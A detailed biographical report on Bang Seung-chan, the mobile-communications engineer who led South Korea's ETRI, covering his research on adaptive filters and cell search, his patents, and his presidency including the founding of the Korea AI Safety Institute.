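# Bang Seung-chan: research career at ETRI and presidency of the institute

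## What posts did Bang Seung-chan hold, and how did he become president of ETRI?

Bang Seung-chan (방승찬) is a South Korean mobile-communications engineer and a former president of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory in Daejeon. His papers and patents give his name as Seung Chan Bang, and some press pages write Bang Seungchan. He became president sometime between July 2022 and early April 2023 and still held the post in April 2026. Bahk Sae-woong (also written Park Se-woong), a Seoul National University professor, succeeded him on 20 May 2026. Digital Today counts Bahk as ETRI's 11th president, which would make Bang the tenth.

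### ETRI and the council that appoints its president

ETRI is a South Korean government-funded research institute, a public laboratory that the state largely pays for but that runs as a separate body. ETRI's *History Overview* traces it to three laboratories that opened in the last two days of December 1976, for electronics, electrical research and testing, and telecommunications. The electrical and telecommunications laboratories merged in 1981. The electronics laboratory joined them in March 1985, and the combined body took the name ETRI. The institute counts its age from 1976, so it marked its 50th anniversary in 2026.

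At the end of 2023, ETRI had about 2,700 employees, some 1,900 of them researchers, and a research budget of 560 million US dollars, according to its MWC Barcelona exhibitor profile, *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute*. ETRI also lists the Korea AI Safety Institute, the national body for research on AI risks, among its units.

Most of ETRI's reputation comes from telephones, memory chips and mobile networks. In 1986 it developed the TDX, a telephone exchange that helped bring a phone line to every Korean household, and in 1989 a four-megabit memory chip that led to larger ones. The first commercial mobile network to use CDMA followed in 1995. CDMA lets many phones share the same radio band by giving each its own code. ETRI singles out ten of its technologies from 1976 to 2016 as either worth more than ten trillion won to the economy or unique in the world. Four of the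 ten are in mobile communications, Bang's own field: CDMA, its third-generation successor WCDMA, the wireless internet system WiBro, and LTE-Advanced. ETRI estimates the total economic effect of its work over fifty years at 494 trillion won, but it published no method for the estimate, which is therefore better treated as ETRI's view of itself than as a measurement.

The president of ETRI answers to the National Research Council of Science and Technology (NST), which in 2024 supported 23 such institutes. NST advertises a vacancy, draws up a shortlist from the applicants and puts the choice to its board, which appoints for three years. Its advertisement for its own chair, NST's *국가과학기술연구회 이사장 초빙*, gives an idea of what an open call at this level involves. In that case, in the summer of 2024, NST wanted a CV, up to five pages on the applicant's achievements and career, and up to five more on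 how the applicant would run and reform the organisation. It barred members of political parties from the job. (The rules for institute presidents may differ in detail.)

A new head can take office the day after NST announces the appointment. NST's board approved Bahk at its 242nd regular meeting in May 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *NST Appoints Seung Park and Seokmin Shin as Heads of ETRI*, which garbles his name as "Seung Park". NST announced the result on 19 May, and his term began the next day. The timing was the same in March 2024, when the board chose Oh Sang-rok to head another of its laboratories, the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST). According to Asia Business Daily's *Dr. Oh Sang-rok, Robotics Expert, Appointed as New Director of KIST*, NST announced the choice on 26 March, and his three-year term was to start on 27 March. Oh was already a principal researcher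 at KIST, while Bahk came to ETRI from a university, so the board evidently appoints both insiders and outsiders.

Most of the delay in appointing a president comes before the vote. KIST had waited about eight months for Oh after his predecessor's term ended. In April 2024, the heads of the national institutes for materials science and fusion energy had also stayed past the end of their terms, and the materials institute was advertising for a successor a second time, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Post-General Election' Major Personnel Changes Expected in Science and Technology*. Bang's start date therefore can't be reliably worked out from when his predecessor's three-year term was due to end.

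### When Bang took office

Bang's predecessor was Kim Myung-jun (also spelled Myung Joon Kim). ETRI held Kim's inauguration on 1 April 2019 (ETRI, 2019), so a three-year term would have ended around the end of March 2022. Kim was still president in July 2022, when he visited the French computing institute Inria to discuss joint research (ETRI, *Photo Archive*). Bang took over after that visit and no later than 7 April 2023, when The Korea Times (2023) quoted him as president in a report on ETRI's speech-recognition technology.

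Bang's selection is sometimes dated to 2023, and the main alternative is December 2022. Both dates fit within those limits, and neither is clearly better supported. They could be reconciled if the board chose him in December 2022 and he took office in 2023. If the gap between selection and taking office was one day, as in 2024 and 2026, the vote would have been at the very end of December, which is possible but would be a coincidence.

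The end of Bang's presidency doesn't settle when it began either. If he had the usual three-year term, a December 2022 start would have taken it to December 2025, several months before he spoke as president at ETRI's anniversary ceremony on 1 April 2026. With a start in early April 2023, the ceremony would have fallen almost exactly at the end of his term. An overrun of a few months would be unremarkable, since Kim's was at least three months, so the closer fit doesn't make the later date more likely. A three-year term from any start date within the limits would have ended at least six weeks before Bahk's began.

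### What he set out to do

Bang came closest to setting out a programme in ETRI's *Technology Pioneer*, an undated greeting he signed as president. It should not be taken for his inaugural address. Bang wrote that South Korea's information and communications industry needed new sources of growth as countries competed for control of technology, and that ETRI's job was to secure the underlying technologies and materials before industry came to depend on them.

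In the heading of his greeting, Bang promises a happy future "through Digital Innovation". He used nearly the same words in April 2023, in the first months of his presidency, when he told The Korea Times that ETRI would keep working to become a "technology pioneer creating a happy future world through digital innovation". The slogan differed little from the message of Kim's inaugural speech, in which Kim promised to transform ETRI "through digitalization" and warned the institute against resting on its past successes. Bang's greeting differs in its emphasis on parts and materials, a more specific aim than anything in the slogan.

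### The dated record

Bang's degrees, the year he joined ETRI and the posts he held before the presidency remain unverified, as do the date of the board's vote and the names of the other candidates, so the table below omits them. ETRI's forty-year history, *한국전자통신연구원 40년사*, has an appendix listing past executives, the executives serving in 2016 and the department heads then reporting directly to the top. If Bang had reached that level by 2016, his name should be there. The short author biographies that engineering journals often print with their papers may give his education.

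| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Kim Myung-jun is still president of ETRI | ETRI |
| Between July 2022 and 7 April 2023 | Bang becomes president | Inferred from the entries above and below |
| 7 April 2023 | A press report quotes Bang as president | The Korea Times |
| 27 June 2024 | Bang, as president, discusses the search for a director for the planned AI Safety Institute | Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* |
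| 1 April 2026 | Bang gives the address at ETRI's 50th anniversary ceremony | ETRI |
| 20 May 2026 | Bahk Sae-woong's three-year term as president begins | Daum's *Two SNU professors named new presidents of ETRI, KRICT* |

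## What did he work on as a researcher?

Bang researched wireless signal processing, mainly how a phone and a base station can find each other, stay synchronised and exchange data over a poor radio channel. His earliest listed papers date from 1994 and give Seoul National University as his affiliation. From 2000 on, he worked on mobile networks.

dblp's *Seung Chan Bang*, a page in an online bibliography of computer science, lists 14 of his papers from 1994 to 2023 and misses at least three others. It gives titles and co-authors but no results, so it establishes what his conference papers of 2001, 2006, 2007 and 2012 were about but not what they found.

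### Filters that survive sudden noise

An adaptive filter is a calculation that keeps correcting itself. To cancel an echo on a telephone line, for example, a device estimates how the line distorts the sound and subtracts the estimated echo. The filter multiplies recent samples of the signal by a set of numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. It compares the total with the signal it should have matched and uses the difference, called the error, to adjust the weights before the next sample.

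The standard method, least mean square (LMS), corrects in proportion to the error:

new weight = old weight + μ × error × input

Here μ, the step size, is a small fixed number. The method works well when the noise is mild. But a lightning strike or an electrical switch can produce a rare, huge spike, which causes the filter to make a large correction to weights that may have been nearly right.

The sign algorithm avoids this by using only the direction of the error, positive or negative, and ignoring its size. Every correction is then equally large, which creates a different problem: small steps take a long time to reach the right weights, and large ones keep overshooting them. Kwong (1986), in *Dual Sign Algorithm for Adaptive Filtering*, proposed using two step sizes, so the dual sign algorithm was not Bang's invention. Li, Lee and Wu (2014), in *A variable step-size sign algorithm for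 channel estimation*, give its rule in a form equivalent to this:

- If the error is no larger than a threshold τ: new weight = old weight + μ × sign(error) × input
- If the error is larger than τ: new weight = old weight + L × μ × sign(error) × input

In most of their simulations, Li and colleagues set τ to 1 and L to 16, so a large error produced a step 16 times the size of the small step.

In an example with invented numbers, a filter has a single weight. The correct value is 1, the current value is 0.80 and the input is always 1. LMS uses a step size of 0.1, and the dual sign algorithm uses 0.01 with τ = 1 and L = 16. A noise spike of −100 in one sample then makes the error −99.8.

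| | LMS | Dual sign |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the spike | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correction caused by the spike | −9.98 | −0.16 |
| Weight after the spike | −9.18 | 0.64 |
| Noise-free samples needed to recover | 38 | 16 |

With a spike ten times larger, the LMS weight would move about ten times as far, while the dual sign weight would still move by only 0.16.

A plain sign algorithm with the small step would have lost just 0.01. The larger step adds speed. If the weight started at −5, the dual sign algorithm would reach the right value in 120 noise-free samples, compared with 600 using the small step alone. Li and colleagues point out that heavy spikes keep triggering the large step, which degrades the result.

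Bang worked out how the algorithm behaves when such spikes occur. Earlier analysis had assumed Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and almost never produces extreme values. In *Performance analysis of the dual sign algorithm with contaminated-Gaussian noise*, Bang, Choi and Ann (1994) instead assumed a mixture of ordinary noise and occasional, much stronger noise. They presented the work at a conference in April. That December, Bang, Ann and Song (1994) published a three-page journal letter on the same problem, *Performance analysis of the dual sign algorithm for additive contaminated-Gaussian noise*. In both papers, computer simulations supported the analysis, and the dual sign algorithm proved less vulnerable to spikes than LMS.

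Twenty years later, Li and colleagues took their noise model from the letter. The noise in their simulations was severe, with spikes hitting one sample in ten in some runs. *A family of normalized dual sign algorithms* (2021) continues work on the algorithm, proposing several variants that settle with a smaller error.

Bang also devised the proportion-sign algorithm with Souguil Ann, his co-author on all the 1994 papers. *A Proportion-Sign Algorithm for Adaptive Filtering and Its Performance Analysis* (Bang and Ann, 1994) introduced it for Gaussian signals, and *A robust algorithm for adaptive FIR filtering and its performance analysis* (Bang and Ann, 1996) extended the analysis to noise with spikes. The algorithm includes LMS as a special case, but it limits how strongly any one error can affect the correction. Bang and Ann found that it converged somewhat faster than LMS, with little extra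 computation and without much loss of final accuracy. This is the more original of his two early lines of work, although dblp lists neither paper.

### Third-generation networks

By 2000 Bang was publishing on CDMA, which uses codes to separate phones' signals. The separation isn't perfect, so each phone's signal adds a little noise to the others, and a network can carry more calls if it wastes less power.

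Beamforming reduces waste by having a base station send the same signal from several antennas with slightly different timing, so that the waves reinforce each other towards one phone and weaken elsewhere. Earlier studies had used repeated random simulations of a simple channel that weakens all frequencies equally. In *Performance analysis of forward link beamforming techniques for DS/CDMA systems* (2000), Kwang Soon Kim, Iickho Song, Bang and Tae-Joong Kim mathematically analysed a harder case, in which echoes from buildings and hills weaken some frequencies more than others. The receiver in their model collects the echoes separately and combines them. They found that beamforming "considerably improved" capacity.

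Three conference papers followed in 2001, all on W-CDMA, the third-generation version of CDMA with a wider band:

- **Power control.** A phone beside the base station can drown out one at the edge of the cell, so the network has to keep adjusting how loudly each phone transmits. JaeHeung Kim, JungIm Kim and Bang analysed this for high data rates.
- **Channel estimation.** A receiver has to measure how the air has distorted a signal before it can undo the damage. When a base station transmits from two antennas, there are two paths to measure. Seok Ho Won, Whan Woo Kim and Bang compared or developed methods for that case.
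- **Handover.** As a phone moves between cells, the new base station has to pick up its signal. W-CDMA base stations need not share a clock, so the new station has to search for the signal's timing. IlGyu Kim, Bang and JaeHeung Kim analysed the part that does the searching.

### LTE and the problem of cell search

LTE, usually marketed as fourth-generation, replaced CDMA with OFDM, which divides data among many narrow frequencies sent at the same time. Bang's 2006 and 2007 papers dealt with transmit diversity in LTE. Radio signals fade in and out as their echoes add up or cancel, but signals from two separate antennas are unlikely to fade at the same moment, so sending through both makes reception more reliable. The 2006 paper applied this to the channels that carry control information. The 2007 paper covered the broadcast channel, which carries basic information for every phone in a cell,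 and used an "open-loop" method, which needs no feedback from the phones.

Before it can use any of those channels, a phone has to find a base station's timing and identity, a process called cell search. *Cell search method in OFDM cellular system, frame transmission method thereof* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2013), a US patent that names Bang last of six inventors, describes how W-CDMA phones did this. The system had 512 codes for telling base stations apart, in 64 groups of eight. Transmissions came in frames of ten milliseconds, each divided into 15 slots. A phone got the slot timing from a signal common to all base stations, and the start of the frame and the code group from a second signal. It then had to test only eight codes instead of 512.

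Those signals suited CDMA but not OFDM, so LTE needed new ones. In the patent's main example, each frame contains five synchronisation symbols, two milliseconds apart. Each symbol carries one of 40 possible sequences, and the order of the five sequences, called the hopping pattern, identifies the code group. Group 0 has the pattern 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, and group 1 has 10, 11, 12, 13, 14.

If a phone switches on partway through a frame and receives 7, 8, 9, 5, 6, it can identify the group, because only group 0 can produce that order. It can also locate the start of the frame, which must fall between the 9 and the 5. This works because the inventors chose 64 patterns whose five possible starting points give 320 different orders. The phone then tests the group's eight codes to identify the cell.

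Any two of the 320 orders agree in at most one position, so a phone can identify the order from any two consecutive symbols. The inventors wanted this because a phone in a call on an older GSM network can search for an LTE cell for only about 4.6 milliseconds at a time, and in the worst case it receives just two symbols in that time. Identifying the order from a single symbol would require at least 320 sequences instead of 40.

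The phone must find the symbols before it can read them. In the patent's design, each symbol uses only every other frequency in its band, which makes the second half of its waveform a copy of the first, or an inverted copy. The phone can therefore compare the incoming signal with itself half a symbol earlier and look for the best match, before identifying the sequence. The symbols can also occupy only the central 1.25 MHz of a channel as wide as 20 MHz, so phones with different bandwidths can all find them.

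*Sequence hopping cell search scheme for OFDM cellular systems* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2008), which lists Bang as the last of four authors, shortened the search to two steps. The phone finds the symbol timing, then corrects its frequency and reads the cell's identity and the start of the frame from the hopping pattern. The researchers tested this alternative to LTE's method with echoes, moving vehicles and frequency errors, and compared the two. Il-Gyu Kim, the paper's first author, developed the idea further in his doctoral thesis, *Cell search methods for OFDM cellular systems* (2009), which aimed to match LTE's performance with a simpler receiver.

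In another paper, *Phase rotation-based synchronisation channel structure for synchronous OFDM cellular system*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2008) dealt with a weakness of cell searches that use two kinds of synchronisation signal. Bang was the third of four authors. In these searches, a phone can use the primary signal to measure the channel and then use that measurement to read the secondary signal. But cells share a small number of primary sequences, so the measurement may not match the cell that the phone is trying to identify. The paper addressed this mismatch with a new signal structure.

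### From sleeping phones to 10 cm positioning

In 2012 Bang, Sunggeun Jin and Dongseung Kwon published an analysis of sleep mode in 802.16m, a mobile broadband standard that competed with LTE. In sleep mode, a phone saves power by switching off its receiver between scheduled checks, but data that arrives while it is off has to wait. The three researchers modelled the waiting data as a queue, with the mathematics used for customers arriving at random at a single counter.

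In two 2014 papers, Bang and his colleagues looked ahead to fifth-generation mobile networks. In *Synchronization and Cell Searcher Design over OFDM Frame Structure*, Chung, Kim and Bang (2014) studied cell search using millimetre waves, which have far higher frequencies than ordinary mobile signals, and tested it in simulations of a high-speed train. Motion shifts the frequency of a received signal, and the shift is larger at higher frequencies. At 300 km/h it can reach about 560 hertz for a 2 GHz signal and about 8,300 hertz for a 30 GHz signal. Of the two signal designs the researchers compared, the one that boosted the power at the frequencies it used was easier to detect and needed simpler hardware. Adding up the energy of several received signals also helped, though how much depended on the train's speed.

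The other 2014 paper, by Won, Bang and three colleagues, described a test-bed for massive MIMO, which means base stations with very large numbers of antennas. They chose the more difficult version, which uses different frequencies for the two directions of traffic. The base station then can't work out the outgoing channel from the signals it receives, so phones have to measure it and report back. *Massive MIMO for Next Generation Wireless Systems* says this can take up to a hundred times the test signals and feedback of a conventional system. Won and his colleagues reduced both the test signals and the feedback by grouping users and aiming beams at them. The test-bed was still at the design stage, but their simulations suggested that it could possibly reach a thousand times the capacity of existing LTE, which was a target for the fifth generation.

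Bang's latest paper in dblp, from 2023, is about locating a device to within 10 centimetres as networks move towards the sixth generation. Kapseok Chang is the first of its nine authors and Bang is the last. The paper is more a survey and a plan than an experiment. It reviews satellite, radio and camera-based methods, among others, and proposes ways to reach 10 cm accuracy both indoors and outdoors.

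The difficulty is mostly one of timing. A network can measure distance by how long a radio signal takes to arrive, and radio travels at the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second. It covers 10 cm in

0.1 m ÷ 300,000,000 m/s ≈ 0.33 billionths of a second.

A clock error of one nanosecond, a billionth of a second, makes the measured distance wrong by 30 cm, three times the allowed error. The clocks of base stations working together to locate a phone have to agree to well within a third of a nanosecond, because echoes and receiver errors also add to the total.

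Researchers have since gone further by measuring the phase of the radio wave, or how far through its cycle it is on arrival. Phase gives a very fine measurement within one wavelength but not the number of whole wavelengths before it, which clock errors make harder to find. According to *Multi-band Carrier Phase Positioning toward 6G* (2026), base stations can synchronise to within picoseconds, or trillionths of a second, by exchanging test signals. Light travels only 0.3 mm in one picosecond. *Millimeter-Scale Absolute Carrier Phase-Based Localization in Multi-Band Systems* (2025) describes a method for refining a position from centimetre to millimetre accuracy by using the phase in several frequency bands. The 10 cm goal was therefore modest compared with research two or three years later, though turning a published method into a service that works in any building would take more work.

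### The patents

US patent records list Bang as a co-inventor of several cell-search methods. The hopping patent described above belongs to ETRI and Samsung. *Cell search method, forward link frame transmission method, apparatus using the same* (Bang, Chang and colleagues, 2012) covers a related method and belongs to ETRI and two South Korean phone companies, KT and SK Telecom. Another ETRI patent, by Kim, Park and colleagues, describes how to identify a cell by combining a primary sequence with a hopping pattern of secondary ones. Bang is listed last among its seven inventors.

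The evidence for his other patents is weaker. It comes from Trea's *Seung-Chan Bang*, a commercial listing that groups patents by inventor name and can mix up people who share one. The listing includes an application for a "rigging tool" from another institution, KAIST, that looks like a namesake's. The 30 most recent grants listed, from July 2019 to January 2025, all belong to ETRI and are in his field, so they are probably his. The table covers 21 of them.

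| Subject | Problem | Grants | First-named inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell search | Finding a base station's timing and identity | 6 | Kap Seok Chang, Il Gyu Kim |
| Paging | Alerting an idle phone to a call or message | 5 | Jae Heung Kim |
| Wireless LAN | Sending data over local networks such as Wi-Fi | 5 | Yu Ro Lee |
| Power saving | Letting a phone switch off its radio between transmissions | 3 | Jae Heung Kim |
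| Random access | Letting phones make first contact without colliding | 2 | Jae Heung Kim |

Patents can take years to be granted, so the recent dates don't show that Bang was still inventing while he was president. The US office granted the hopping patent in April 2013, but it goes back to a Korean application of November 2005. The grants also don't show that any of the inventions is essential to a standard, meaning that nobody could build a compliant phone without it. Companies make that claim separately, in declarations to standards bodies.

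### How much of the work was his own

Bang was first author on both 1994 papers on the dual sign algorithm and on both papers on the proportion-sign algorithm. The first author has usually done most of the work. He is not first author on any later paper in dblp's list, and he is last author on eight of the 11 papers listed from 2000 onwards.

In engineering, the last place often goes to the head of the group, which would fit a man who later ran the institute, but it can equally mean the smallest contribution. Nor can readers tell from an author list who supplied an idea, who supervised the work and who secured the money. Patents are slightly more informative, because US law requires every named inventor to have helped conceive at least one of the claims, but they don't show which claim Bang worked on or how much he contributed. The order of names on a patent can also mislead. Bang comes first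 in the public summary of the patent shared with KT and SK Telecom only because the summary lists the inventors alphabetically, and the patent itself lists Kim first.

Il-Gyu Kim is the best-known candidate for the main credit for cell search. He was the first author of the 2008 paper, the first-named inventor on the hopping patent and the author of a thesis on the subject. He also co-wrote seven of Bang's 11 papers from 2000 onwards, so the two worked together for more than two decades. Bang may well have shaped the research without leading each paper.

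## What did he do as president, and what has he done since?

During Bang's presidency, the South Korean government cut the national research budget for the first time in 33 years and founded the Korea AI Safety Institute inside ETRI. Bang's own decisions are harder to trace because ETRI's public records mostly list events without identifying who was responsible for them.

### His priorities for ETRI

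In his greeting as president, Bang listed ETRI's priorities: 5G and 6G mobile networks, AI and software, AI chips and other non-memory chips, the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), cybersecurity, supercomputers and quantum computers, and materials and devices. The list covers so much of electronics that it rules out very little, though it doesn't include AI safety. He gave no budgets or targets with the list.

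He also committed ETRI to supporting the government's digital strategy and turning research into products and start-ups. He promised ESG management, which means considering the environment, society and good governance when running an organisation.

ETRI's structure matched much of the list. According to its organisation page, its units in or after August 2025 included two AI laboratories, a laboratory for ground and satellite communications, and a metaverse laboratory. Bang may have inherited some or all of these.

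The Humanoid Robot Systems Research Division appears to date from his presidency. ETRI's photo archive lists its creation without a date, between events of June and August 2025. Robots weren't among the priorities in the greeting, so the division is the best evidence of a new direction under Bang. A new research division would normally need the president's approval, though the idea may have come from someone else. A later ETRI list of units adds an aerospace semiconductor department, which may have opened after he left.

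### The budget cut

In August 2023, the science ministry emailed ETRI and the other institutes under NST to warn them that they would get less government money for research projects than planned, The Korea Times reported, citing unnamed sources. ETRI's cut was 29 percent. The government was short of tax revenue.

That December, the National Assembly approved a national research and development budget of 26.5 trillion won for 2024, 4.6 trillion won, or 15 percent, less than in 2023, according to *National Assembly approves historic 15% cut to R&D budget* (2023). The total differed only slightly from the government's proposal.

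ETRI's 29 percent was nearly twice the national rate, but it's hard to convert into dollars. Applied to the entire 2023 research budget listed by MWC Barcelona, it would be about 160 million US dollars. The real loss was probably smaller, because the warning covered only government money for projects. The final allocation may also have differed from the August figure.

Bang had no say in the size of the cut, but he would have had some influence over how ETRI absorbed it. It is unclear which projects he protected and which he let go, though those choices would reveal more about his priorities than the greeting does.

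### Conferences, exhibitions and the 50th anniversary

Bang represented ETRI publicly at its annual conference, where the institute shows its latest work. He spoke at the 2023 event in Seoul, which featured AI chips, quantum computing and 6G, according to The Korea Times' *Korea showcases AI chips, 6G tech to maintain competitiveness* (2023). All three were among his priorities. The theme of the June 2024 conference was coexisting with AI.

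The 2025 conference took place in June at COEX, a convention centre in Seoul, under the theme "ETRI Today, Korea Tomorrow". About 2,000 people came, by ETRI's count. Bang presented the institute's achievements himself, alongside live demonstrations.

ETRI also promoted itself internationally. It exhibited at the IFA electronics fair in Berlin in September 2023 and invited 19 foreign ambassadors to an event on research cooperation in November 2024. On 6 January 2026 it had its own booth for the first time at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. In March it showed mobile technology at MWC, the industry's main trade fair.

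The technical results of these years are even harder to credit to a president, because research takes so long. For example, Baek (2023) reported in *Display expert wins ETRI Researcher of the Year award* that Bang presented the award in April 2023 to Kang Chan-mo, who had developed a key technology for the tiny OLED displays in virtual-reality devices. Bang had been president for nine months at most, so much of Kang's work probably came before his presidency.

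The same caution applies to two later successes. ETRI's researchers developed a supercomputer accelerator chip that can do eight trillion calculations a second at the high precision that scientific work often needs. In August 2025, Brazil adopted ETRI's transmission technology for its next generation of television broadcasting, after North American standards had included it. Bang's presidency may have helped either project, but both probably drew on years of earlier work.

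On 1 April 2026, Bang gave the address at ETRI's 50th anniversary ceremony in Daejeon. According to DigitalToday, he said ETRI had "laid the foundation for national economic development" and would lead the way in securing South Korea's future over the next half-century. The guests took a digital pledge to defend "AI sovereignty", broadly a country's ability to develop and control its own AI.

ETRI used the occasion to publicise the 131.3 billion won it had earned in patent royalties over the previous three years. Asia Business Daily reported 101.2 billion won in technology royalties for the three years to mid-2024. If the two figures count the same kind of income, royalties rose by about 30 percent. Much of that money probably came from older inventions, since companies pay for patents long after the research is over.

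ETRI also said it had received top grades in official evaluations of its research and management. DigitalToday's report doesn't give the years of those evaluations, and an institute celebrating its anniversary had reason to mention good grades and leave out complaints. Staff, unions or politicians may have criticised Bang's management. Any such criticism, and any reply from ETRI, would most likely appear in Korean-language coverage of the National Assembly's annual audits, which was not checked for this report.

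### The Korea AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute came out of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where South Korea, Britain and eight other countries adopted a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. President Yoon Suk-yeol said at the summit that South Korea would work to establish such an institute. His science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced that it would be part of ETRI.

Lee said the country could not ignore "our anxiety over associated risks to our society", according to *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). He pointed out that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also be used in medical devices and deepfakes, and that it was crucial to tell good applications from bad ones.

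Reports of Lee's announcement don't mention Bang lobbying for ETRI to be the host, though he may have done so. His involvement became clear a month later, when he was pushing to open the institute before the end of the year and looking for someone to run it.

He discussed the search at a press conference on 27 June 2024. Generative AI was advancing rapidly and its risks were growing, he said, so safety needed both voluntary efforts by companies and a role for government. In the remarks that Asia Business Daily quotes, he didn't name particular risks. The newspaper itself listed three that the institute planned to study: hallucinations, meaning false statements that an AI presents as fact; misuse; and the dangers of AI acting with more autonomy. (The same article puts the Seoul summit in June, a month too late.)

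Bang said that Ha Jung-woo was "also a candidate" for director. Ha headed the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, part of the South Korean internet company Naver. It is unclear whether he had applied or agreed to be considered.

Hiring from a company like Naver would have been difficult under the old pay rules, which capped researchers' salaries at government-funded institutes. According to Asia Business Daily, Naver's chief executive earned 600 million won in 2023 before bonuses, twice as much as the head of the Institute for Basic Science, who was among the best-paid heads of government-funded institutes. The day before the press conference, the government had announced that institutes could spend their royalty income on staff, which effectively removed the cap.

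ETRI stood to gain more than any other institute from the change. It had earned 42.4 percent of the technology royalties of all 25 government-funded institutes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Receives 'Presidential Citation' at Inventors' Day Ceremony*. Its royalties came to 101.2 billion won over three years, or about 34 billion won a year. ETRI could now afford to pay the director more than it paid Bang, since even a salary of 600 million won would have taken less than 2 percent of a year's royalties.

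Bang said the new rules had "opened" a path to hiring the best scholars. He argued that, besides the money, top candidates would want the job because the institute would be the only one of its kind in the country and would handle work of national importance.

In his keynote speech at ETRI's conference that week, Bang also said, "There is an increasing observation that AI will surpass humans within five years." He was relaying a view he thought was spreading, and the quotation doesn't show whether he shared it or what AI would surpass humans at. Asia Business Daily took him to mean that AI could become powerful enough to threaten people, so research on managing it should start as soon as possible. That reading fits his campaign to open the institute, but the threat and the urgency come from the newspaper's explanation, not his quoted words.

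The institute opened on 27 November 2024, within the year as Bang had planned. Its first director was Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, not Ha. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) doesn't mention Kim's salary or how many other candidates there were, so it's impossible to tell whether the new pay rules helped Bang get a scholar for the post.

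The institute is part of ETRI but is in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, rather than at ETRI's headquarters in Daejeon. It researches the abuse of AI and the loss of control over it. Kim said at the opening that the institute would help South Korean companies reduce risks that could hold them back, "rather than working as a regulatory body". Ha didn't become director, but Ha's employer, Naver, was among the 24 companies, universities and other organisations that first joined the institute's research consortium.

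Kim also spoke for the institute about its early plans. He told reporters that South Korea would join Japan and Singapore in studying why AI answers the same question differently across languages and cultures. He had discussed with European officials how South Korean firms that complied with AI laws at home might gain exemptions in Europe. Bang's clearest contribution therefore came in the months before the opening, when he publicised the institute and the search for its director.

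### The end of his presidency

Bahk Sae-woong succeeded Bang on 20 May 2026 for a term that runs until 19 May 2029, Daum reported. If Bang served until the day before Bahk took over, his presidency lasted longer than the usual three years.

| Bang's start | Length of his presidency | Time beyond three years |
|---|---|---|
| Just after Kim Myung-jun's July 2022 visit to France | About 3 years 10 months | About 10 months |
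| December 2022 | About 3 years 5 months | About 5 months |
| 7 April 2023, the latest possible date | 3 years and 6 weeks | 6 weeks |

Most likely, Bang stayed on while NST looked for a successor, as Kim had before him. But the last dated record of Bang as president is from 1 April 2026, and an acting head could have covered the seven weeks before Bahk arrived. It is also unclear whether Bang applied for another term. Asia Business Daily's report of the board's decision mentions neither him nor any unsuccessful candidate.

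NST replaced Bang with Bahk, who is also a wireless engineer. Bahk, born in 1962, has a doctorate in systems engineering from the University of Pennsylvania and worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In 1994 he became a professor at Seoul National University, with which Bang was affiliated at the time.

Bahk's first programme had much in common with Bang's. According to DigitalToday, he stressed 6G and several kinds of AI in his inaugural address. He also spoke of a "warm world" through AI and digital innovation, much as Bang had promised a happy one. But Bahk also named "safe AGI" as a strategic area. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. He promised to lower the barriers between departments and to treat failures as something to learn from.

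The bigger change may be in how ETRI gets its work. *박세웅 ETRI 원장 “AI 기반 국가임무 중심 연구기관으로 대전환”* (송, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Bahk announced a "great transformation" into an institute centred on national missions. He wanted ETRI to depend less on research that the government commissions and to concentrate on what the country needs. One of his reasons was the abolition of the project-based system, under which institutes had to win much of their funding one project at a time. That was a change in national policy, so Bahk's plan isn't necessarily a judgement on how Bang ran ETRI.

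Bang's activities since 20 May 2026 are unknown. No new post is known, whether as a professor, adviser or research fellow, but such appointments often get little coverage, so this is weak evidence that he has retired. The last dated record of him is from the anniversary ceremony of 1 April 2026, where he handed ETRI's new 50-year history to Yang Seung-taek, a former information and communication minister.
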